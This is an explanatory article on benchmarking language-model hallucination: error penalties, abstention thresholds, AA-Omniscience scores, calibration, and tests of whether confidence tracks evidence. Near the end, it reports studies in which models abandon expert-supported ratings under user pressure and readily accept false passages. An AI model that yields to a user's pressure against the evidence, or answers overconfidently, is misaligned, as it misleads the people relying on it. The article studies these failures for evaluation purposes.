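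The calculation assumes that candidates care only about their average score. A risk-averse candidate prefers a guaranteed 0 to a gamble and will leave some questions blank even when answering would raise their average score. An equally knowledgeable but bolder candidate then gets a higher mark, so negative marking partly measures willingness to take risks. Language models more often make the opposite mistake, answering when doing so lowers their average score.

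### Choosing L from the cost of an error

The penalty should equal the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, with both measured relative to abstaining.

Suppose a correct answer saves the user 10 minutes of looking it up. If a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, L is 3 and the model should be at least 75% sure before answering. If the user would notice the error within 2 minutes, perhaps because a line of code fails to run, L is 0.2 and the threshold is about 17%, so the model can answer even when it is probably wrong. If the error wastes 90 minutes, L is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

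L also depends on how else the user could get the answer. If looking it up would take an hour, a correct answer saves 60 minutes, so an error that wastes 30 minutes gives an L of only 0.5. Someone with no other good source should want the model to guess more.

A hypothetical example shows what happens when the penalty doesn't match the use. A perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 95% sure of its answers to 40 of them, 60% sure on another 40 and 20% sure on the last 20. It answers whenever the test's penalty makes answering worthwhile. The last two columns give the total value to users for whom a wrong answer does 1 or 9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

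| Penalty in the test | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Value if an error costs 1 | Value if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 32 | −240 |
| 1 | 62 | 18 | 20 | 44 | −100 |
| 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 36 | 20 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is too small, the model answers questions its users would want it to decline. Users who lose 9 points per error would be better off with no assistant than with one tuned to a penalty of 1. If the penalty is too large, the model abstains too often. At a penalty of 9, it declines 40 questions that it would have got right 60% of the time, so users who lose only 1 point per error miss out on a net 8 points. At a penalty of 99, the model makes no errors but is useless.

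Declining a question gives up at most the 1 point a correct answer would have earned, while answering can lose up to L points. This is a reason to lean towards a larger penalty when the harm from a wrong answer is uncertain and possibly high. However, large penalties also make scores more sensitive to single wrong answers and grading mistakes. At L = 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, and marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the total by 10 points.

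Even a small penalty can change which model scores higher. On the SimpleQA results given earlier, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but its error rate was 56 points higher. Any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Anthropic's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, uses a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues say this is arguably better than a threshold of zero but not right for every use.

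### Closed and open rubrics

A test can apply a penalty without mentioning it to the model (a closed rubric) or state the scoring along with the question (an open rubric).

With a closed rubric, the model has no information about how much an error matters. As Kalai and colleagues point out, OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Two developers could both follow that ranking and train models with very different thresholds for answering. A closed test would then favour the model whose threshold happened to be closer to the examiner's, and no model could be best at every penalty unless it was always right.

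An open rubric removes this problem, because a model can answer freely at L = 0 and cautiously at L = 9. It also makes the exact penalty less contentious. Kalai and colleagues argue that the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as each question states its own. Testing the same questions at several thresholds shows whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

They want developers to add these instructions to established tests such as SWE-bench. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that a few extra tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. (Some public leaderboards do already include a penalty.)

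### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested both kinds of rubric in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and say that an ideal model would not attempt questions it isn't confident about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers.

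The experiment tested whether a developer who follows the scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted; otherwise, the reply became "I don't know".

The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) With the closed rubric, the models saw only the question, and the researchers rescored the same answers at each penalty. With the open rubric, the researchers added a line telling the model to abstain if its confidence was below the threshold and stating the credit for abstaining. At L = 0, the line told the model never to abstain, so the check had it pick the better of its two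 answers instead.

Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
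| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered plain accuracy, the usual headline figure, for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy, shown in the first column, would reject the technique. The difference between the two closed-rubric columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share fell from 28% to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Losing 10 points of correct answers to avoid 19 points of errors is worthwhile at any penalty above about 0.5. For GPT-5, errors fell from 44% to 14% and accuracy fell by 7 points, which is worthwhile at an even lower penalty.

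The check raised every model's score at every penalty under the open rubric. At L = 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while scoring by accuracy under a closed rubric discourages it.

The penalty accounts for much of this, though. At L = 1, the check helped all four models at least as much with the closed rubric as with the open one. The advantage specific to the open rubric is at L = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy, but the check involves no abstaining there. The gain of 1 or 2 points comes from choosing between two answers, so it doesn't show that a method based on abstention can do better on plain accuracy.

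Stating the rule had a clearer benefit. Without the check, it raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. It also helped Claude Opus 4.5, a cautious model, compete on accuracy. Claude declined about a third of the questions when given no rule, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions told it to guess.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At L = 3, that means fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases except one, but the increase was far too small.

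The check also helped at these penalties, but agreement between two answers is weak protection when errors are heavily penalised. In a rough calculation from the closed-rubric columns for L = 3, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 0.34 with the check and GPT-5 about 0, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would stay below zero, at about −0.09 and −0.26. Like other methods based on sampling, the check can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

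It also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which at least roughly doubles the cost. The experiment used one set of short factual questions with each model's default settings, so it demonstrates the incentives but is a poor basis for ranking the four models.

Two other studies found weaker responses to a stated threshold or penalty. Moon gave the same wording to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that varying the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained. Publishing the penalty makes the test fair, but a model may still need training to use it.

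### What a single penalty leaves out

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, which makes closed rubrics more realistic. This is a serious limitation of open rubrics, because a model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions scoring and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. When GPT-5 saw only the question, it was wrong 44% of the time and declined about 7%, and no open-rubric score would reveal that. Developers can set a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but this works only if the model follows it. It seems sensible to report a closed-rubric score with a penalty alongside the open one.

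The harm from errors also varies within a single test. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Even on the lift question, overestimating the limit is worse than underestimating it. A single penalty for the whole test can therefore be too high for some questions and too low for others. Suppose an error deserves a penalty of 1 point on half the questions and 9 on the other half. Using the average penalty of 5 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.83. A model that is 70% sure will then decline the low-stakes questions, where answering would gain 0.4 points on average. A model that is 85% sure will answer the high-stakes ones, where answering loses 0.5 points on average.

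A separate penalty for each question would solve this in principle. Kalai and colleagues call penalties based on real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their stated thresholds avoid this difficulty because they test only whether a model can follow a given level of caution. Judging how much caution a situation needs is a different skill. A closed rubric with penalties suited to each context could measure it, if people could agree on the penalties.

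The scoring also has only three outcomes: correct, wrong and no answer. A model that says "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain" gets the same score as one that says "1912", so it gains nothing by admitting doubt. A date that is wrong by a day is penalised as much as one that is wrong by a century, and a long biography with one false detail may count as a wrong answer.

Scores also depend on which hedged replies count as abstentions. When Moon used the wording from the SimpleQA experiment, a language model grader classified about 20% of replies as abstentions. More than a third of those had no clear abstention in the first sentence. A grader that checked only the start of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" would have produced quite different scores.

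Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", but argue that it at least gives "I don't know" a place, which right-or-wrong grading does not. Scoring a model's stated probability could give credit for hedging, but calibration error alone would be a poor replacement for the penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers every question wrongly, and states 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero.

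## Scoring models with the penalty and reading the result

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public leaderboard called AA-Omniscience. Each model's net score is its right answers minus its wrong ones, which amounts to an error penalty of 1. The leaderboard also reports each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate is easy to misread, and the model that leads on one of these three figures often does poorly on another.

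### Questions and grading

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped ambiguous ones. It also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard. Models answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools.

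The instructions tell the model to give only the answer and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. This is halfway between a closed and an open rubric, because the instructions state that errors are worse than abstentions but not how much worse.

A second language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8.

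| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | 1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted | 0 |

Some gradings are debatable. In the grader's instructions, a reply that claims not to know who devised a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, counts as not attempted. A reply of "1.5" for a software version numbered 1.5.0 counts as wrong, so it scores two points less than the full answer.

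### Net score and hallucination rate

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The denominator of the net score is all the questions, but the denominator of the hallucination rate is only the questions the model failed to get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* therefore incorrectly defines the hallucination rate as the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate correctly except that it leaves partial answers out of the denominator.

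In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The model must therefore have answered 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrongly, which leaves 6% that it declined or got partly right. Its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't get fully right. Of the answers that were simply right or wrong, 37/94, or 39%, were wrong.

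Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate, at 55% according to Artificial Analysis, but its net score was 33, which means 22% of its replies were wrong. It declined or partly answered the other 23%. Its share of correct answers was 2 points lower than GPT-5.5's and its share of wrong answers was 15 points lower, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 2/15, or about 0.13.

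The table shows the same calculation for other models. The last column gives their scores with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%. Most entries are calculated from rounded figures and could be off by a point or more.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered | Net score | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
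| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 54% | 5 | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 71% | 33 | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 74% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% | 67 | 43 |

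Only Fable 5.2's score stays above zero at a penalty of 3. The comparison is a little unfair to the other models, because their prompts didn't mention that penalty and they might have declined more questions if it had been stated.

Small gaps between models deserve little weight. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and got almost the same scores each time, but every run used the same questions. For GPT-5.5, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of about 1.2 points.

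### From just above zero to 67

When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only models of 36 to score above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, so that four of 40 models were above zero. Its hallucination rate was 88%, so its lead came from knowing more answers.

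The top score had risen to 33 by spring 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis ranked it first with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In Anthropic's results, correct answers rose by 31 percentage points between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, while wrong answers fell by only 7 and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 73%. The newer model knew far more, but when it didn't know an answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance. The questions Fable 5.1 missed were presumably harder, so the two hallucination rates aren't quite comparable. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on net score and accuracy but fifteenth for how rarely it hallucinated.

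OpenAI's improvement, by contrast, came mostly from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra's net score implies an accuracy of roughly 62%, so wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to about 19%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

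Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the previous one, so the rise from Fable 5.1's 43 is probably real progress. The size of the improvement is unclear because the two scores come from different questions and graders.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, each at a different effort setting. The lowest of these scores is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly.

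Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, so its users would be better off with a model that never answered. Carbon would score higher at that penalty even if it got only 6% of the questions right.

### What each number hides

A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. In autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the first version, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many expert questions correctly, so it must have declined to answer nearly all of them. On version 1.1, the similarly small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

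Even among models that do answer, a low rate doesn't mean the answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81%, but when it answered, it was right slightly more often than Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If GPT-5.5 had correctly answered the 6% of questions that it declined or only partly answered, it would have been right on 63% and wrong on the same 37%, but its hallucination rate would have risen from 86% to 100%.

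This affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. Instead of the net score, the index uses accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. For Fable 5.2, these contribute 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 43 = 10.05 points. If the model correctly answered another 1% of all questions instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, and the contribution would fall to 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.00, even though the model made no more errors.

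The net score has a different weakness. It combines two quantities into one, so a model that answers everything and is right half the time scores 0, the same as a model that never answers. It also fixes the confidence threshold at 50%. If a model is 55% sure, answering gains 0.1 points on average, although 45% of such answers will be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in a pub quiz, but not for questions about drug doses.

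Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, so that a model answering everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 and no longer tie with one that refuses everything. But this would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to one-third, which seems like the wrong direction for a test that includes law and health.

Most of these problems disappear if a developer reports the shares of answers that were correct, partially correct, wrong and declined. Anyone can then calculate the score with a penalty that suits their own use. The developer should also report the test version, the instructions and the model's effort setting. A breakdown by subject helps too, since at launch Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

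Where a source gives only two of the three headline figures, the third follows from

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score)/(100 − accuracy)

with accuracy and net score both out of 100. The formula is also a useful check. One board on the company's site had Claude 4.1 Opus at a hallucination rate of 0%, but the accuracy and net score in Jackson and colleagues' paper give 49%. A missing value is a likelier explanation than a perfect model.

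These shares don't measure how often models are wrong in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and all in English, and most assistants can look things up. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which might favour related models.

### Net scores in laboratories' own reports

Anthropic uses net scores in its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests of factual knowledge without web search. One of them, 100Q-Hard, is Anthropic's own set of difficult, human-written questions. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main measure is the net score.

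In the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions of this kind. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so the additional incorrect answers must slightly outnumber the additional correct ones.

A small drop in net score can hide a much larger loss for users who are seriously harmed by errors. Suppose a new model gives 5 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Its net score falls by 1 point, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score falls by 13. Anthropic's description avoids this problem because it covers the changes in both right and wrong answers.

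Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rates changed on launch day, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra's reported rate had been about two-thirds lower than Sol's, and after the revision it was nearly four-fifths lower.

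Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models. Both sets of figures favour Astra, but they differ too much to be measuring the same thing. A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

### Scoring probabilities as well as answers

All these scores treat an answer the same way whether the model was nearly certain of it or barely preferred it. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) proposes the Distributional Correctness Score to account for this difference. It uses the probability a model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know".

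Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 50%. The first gives 45% to a wrong option and 5% to "I don't know", while the second gives 5% to the wrong option and 45% to "I don't know". Both pick the right option, so both score 1 point under a net score. But if each model sampled its answer from these probabilities, the first would average 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 points and the second 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The Distributional Correctness Score is designed to distinguish such cases, because putting the remaining probability on a wrong answer is more dangerous than putting it on abstaining.

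Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The method needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't suit open questions like those in AA-Omniscience, or models whose makers reveal only the text. Written reasoning is also a problem for the method, because it can make the probability of the final answer look close to certain.

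The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam works around the lack of access by having the model state its confidence with each answer. A calibration error, similar to ECE, then measures the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

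Calibration error is hard to interpret without accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 10% of the questions right, its calibration error is 80 percentage points. If a later version gets 70% right with the same stated confidence, the error falls to 20 points, even though its confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When accuracy is rising fast, a falling calibration error is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at judging their own answers, and it should be reported with AUROC or the Brier score.

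Leaderboards often leave out confidence. HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Artificial Analysis runs it with the official instructions, which ask for a confidence, but its methodology provides only for reporting accuracy.

Using the model's stated confidences, a tester could calculate the score at any penalty from a single run by treating every answer below a chosen confidence as an abstention. This would show how well a system that filtered answers by confidence could do, but not when the model itself would abstain, since Wang and colleagues found that models often keep answering when their own stated confidence and the penalty imply that they should abstain.

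## Testing whether confidence follows the evidence

On a leaderboard, a model answers each question once, with one fixed set of information. A good calibration score there doesn't show that the model's confidence depends on its evidence. Suppose a model answers a set of questions correctly 90% of the time when it sees a key document and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If half the trials include the document and the model states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated even though the document doesn't affect its confidence. To detect this, a tester has to ask the same question several times with different evidence. The tester also has to decide what the confidence should have been each time, and there are at least three defensible ways to do so.

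### Three targets for confidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. One of its questions is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A model can still answer correctly if it remembers that Christina Applegate played Kelly Bundy.

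| Target | Right level of confidence here | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's chance of being right | High | The model remembers the role |
| What the documents support | Low | No document gives the role |
| An expert panel's rating of all the evidence | Very high | The broadcasts settle the matter |

For a model that never learned the role, the first target would be low and the other two would stay the same.

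A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know the chance that it is right, and thresholds based on error penalties also rely on this chance. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers and grading them, as Li and colleagues do. However, it includes answers that are right for a poor reason, so on a yes-or-no question it is still about 50% even when the documents are useless.

The documents are the better target when someone must be able to check the answer against them. A lawyer who asks about a contract wants to know what that contract says, and an answer based on a clause the model remembers from similar contracts could do harm. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from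 Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This definition doesn't require a known correct answer, but it allows a context to be sufficient and wrong, and it doesn't allow for degrees of sufficiency.

Expert ratings are useful for claims that nobody can yet mark right or wrong, such as projections of the climate in 2080. They can reflect the quality of the studies and how far the studies agree. But they take a lot of expert work, and it isn't obvious what probability a rating of "medium confidence" stands for.

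The first two targets often conflict. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of those questions had only two possible answers, and in other cases the documents supplied part of the answer and the model worked out the rest. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. A model that was confident in these answers would fail a test based on the documents but might pass one based on its chance of being right.

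### Changing the evidence and nothing else

The basic procedure is to keep the question fixed and change one property of the evidence at a time.

| Property | Example of a change | Confidence in the original answer should |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Remove one of two documents needed for the answer | Fall |
| Relevance | Add a document about something else | Stay the same |
| Reliability | Replace a research institute with an anonymous post as the source | Fall |
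| Agreement | Add a report that gives a different answer | Fall |
| Independence | Replace two separate reports with copies of the first | Fall |

Each change can also alter something else, so the test needs controls. Removing a document shortens the prompt, and a model might react to the length. Li and colleagues fill the gaps with related but unhelpful paragraphs and shuffle the order, so that neither the number of paragraphs nor their position reveals how much evidence there is. A version with no evidence shows what the model can do from memory. Questions about invented people rule out memory as a source of answers, because the model can't have learned anything about them.

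The test should also control for the wording of the prompt. In a study of medical cases described below, naming the answer options instead of labelling them A and B lowered stated confidence by 3.2 percentage points. If changing the evidence shifts confidence by no more than that, the shift could easily come from the wording.

It also matters which claim the confidence refers to. Most tests ask how sure the model is of the answer it gave. If new evidence leads the model to change its answer, it may be just as sure of the new one, and the average confidence will hardly move. Asking for the probability of one fixed answer in every version avoids this problem.

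### Irrelevant and conflicting evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems. They altered passages that supported the right answer by replacing the true sentences with false ones, removing about half the sentences, or mixing true and false sentences. For science and trivia, they also used a "coincidental" version, in which the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory. They took the irrelevant passages from other questions.

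These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using the confidence it stated.

| Evidence shown | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Original passage plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| False sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage for another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

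The original passage raised accuracy by 18.5 points but confidence by only 6, because confidence was already above 92% with no evidence and had little room to rise.

Kim and colleagues' standard is that irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged, and both models failed it. But the irrelevant passages also made the models less accurate. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy and confidence both fell by 14 points, accuracy from 67% to 53% and confidence from 85% to 71%. If confidence should track the chance of being right, it fell by the correct amount, and the fault is that irrelevant passages made the answers worse. Passages from a completely different field, such as mathematics problems attached to science questions, did less damage.

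Kim and colleagues found that conflicting evidence had no significant overall effect on confidence, although GPT-4o's stated confidence did fall (p = 0.003). The worst case was GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems with false worked solutions, where its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

These averages measure the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, and that answer can change. In the paper's example, a model that has read a true passage says with 90% confidence that animal cells use mitochondria to convert food into energy. After reading a false passage, it answers "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. Its stated confidence has fallen by only 10 points, but its confidence in mitochondria must have fallen from 90% to 20% or less. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether belief in the right answer fell by a reasonable amount, though it does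 show that the models were far too ready to accept what they read.

A second experiment varied the reliability of the evidence. Every passage contained the right answer, but some cited a reputable source, recent findings or a controlled experiment, while others cited an anonymous post, older findings or a casual observation. Some passages were also more detailed than others. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement among samples (p = 0.038), but didn't consistently raise token probability. Higher stated confidence didn't always come with greater accuracy, which sometimes fell when the source was more reputable or the passage more detailed.

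### Missing and conflicting symptoms

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 45 descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression. The evidence ranged from strongly favouring one condition, through evenly balanced, to strongly favouring the other. At each strength, some descriptions were clear, some included symptoms of the other condition, and some left out useful information such as test results. The model read each description in three prompt formats, which gave 135 trials. Each time, it had to choose a diagnosis, state its confidence and say whether it needed more information.

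In Nazzal's regression, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points (p < 0.001), while conflicting information lowered it by 0.1 (p = 0.94). Nazzal concludes that the model responded to missing information but not to conflicting information.

Average confidence did fall when symptoms conflicted, which suggests a milder conclusion. It was 81% on clear descriptions, 77% on conflicting ones and 71% on incomplete ones. The regression compares cases with the same net evidence, so it shows only that conflict had no effect beyond reducing the net evidence. Responding to conflict in this way may be right. If the scores work like the logarithms of likelihood ratios, five points for Alzheimer's and two against it justify the same confidence as three points for it and none against.

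The model seems overconfident in other cases. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with symptoms of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, but its confidence averaged 73%. On the evenly balanced cases, it requested more information every time, yet gave about 64% to 71% confidence in its chosen diagnosis, when about 50% would have been appropriate.

This was a small pilot, with nine trials from just three patients. Testing stronger models would require a harder version. GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed every case that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was 79%, so it was too cautious on this test.

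### Expert ratings under pressure from the user

A model's confidence can also be tested by having a user dispute the evidence. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using expert ratings as the target. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose authors rate their confidence in each main finding. A rating of "very high" means strong evidence and high consensus, while "low" means inconclusive evidence and disagreement among experts.

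Nineteen open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters had to choose the rating from four options. The prompt gave the claim alone, the claim with a summary of the evidence, both of these with the research gaps, or all three with the experts' explanation of their rating. The user was either neutral or pushed for a wrong rating at the far end of the scale by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing other researchers. The four levels of context and four types of user prompt gave 16 conditions.

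The table shows how often four of the models chose the experts' rating when the user claimed that other researchers disagreed with it.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With experts' explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

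Without pressure from the user, Mistral-7B matched the experts on 52.9% of the claims when it saw only the claim, so the user's remark removed nearly all of its correct ratings. Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen resist the pressure, but it made Llama and Gemma less resistant until they saw the experts' explanation. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of research gaps, without an overall judgement, leaves models more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

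The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. The experts' explanations use the same standard terms as the ratings, so the prompt often contains the answer. Even with this help, these models got 41% to 53% of the ratings wrong.

A model that always answered "high" is a useful baseline for the neutral results. It would do slightly better than Mistral did, because the experts rated 54% of the claims "high". Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to other researchers, but this may be only because its answers hardly depended on the prompt at all.

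Accuracy treats all wrong ratings alike, so Koneru and colleagues also used the ranked probability score. For each of the three boundaries between the four ratings, they took the difference between the probability the model put above the boundary and the correct value, which is 1 if the correct rating is above the boundary and 0 if it is below. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. If the correct rating is "high", putting all the probability on "medium" scores 1 and putting it all on "low" scores 2. Both this score and accuracy got worse under the most damaging kinds of pressure.

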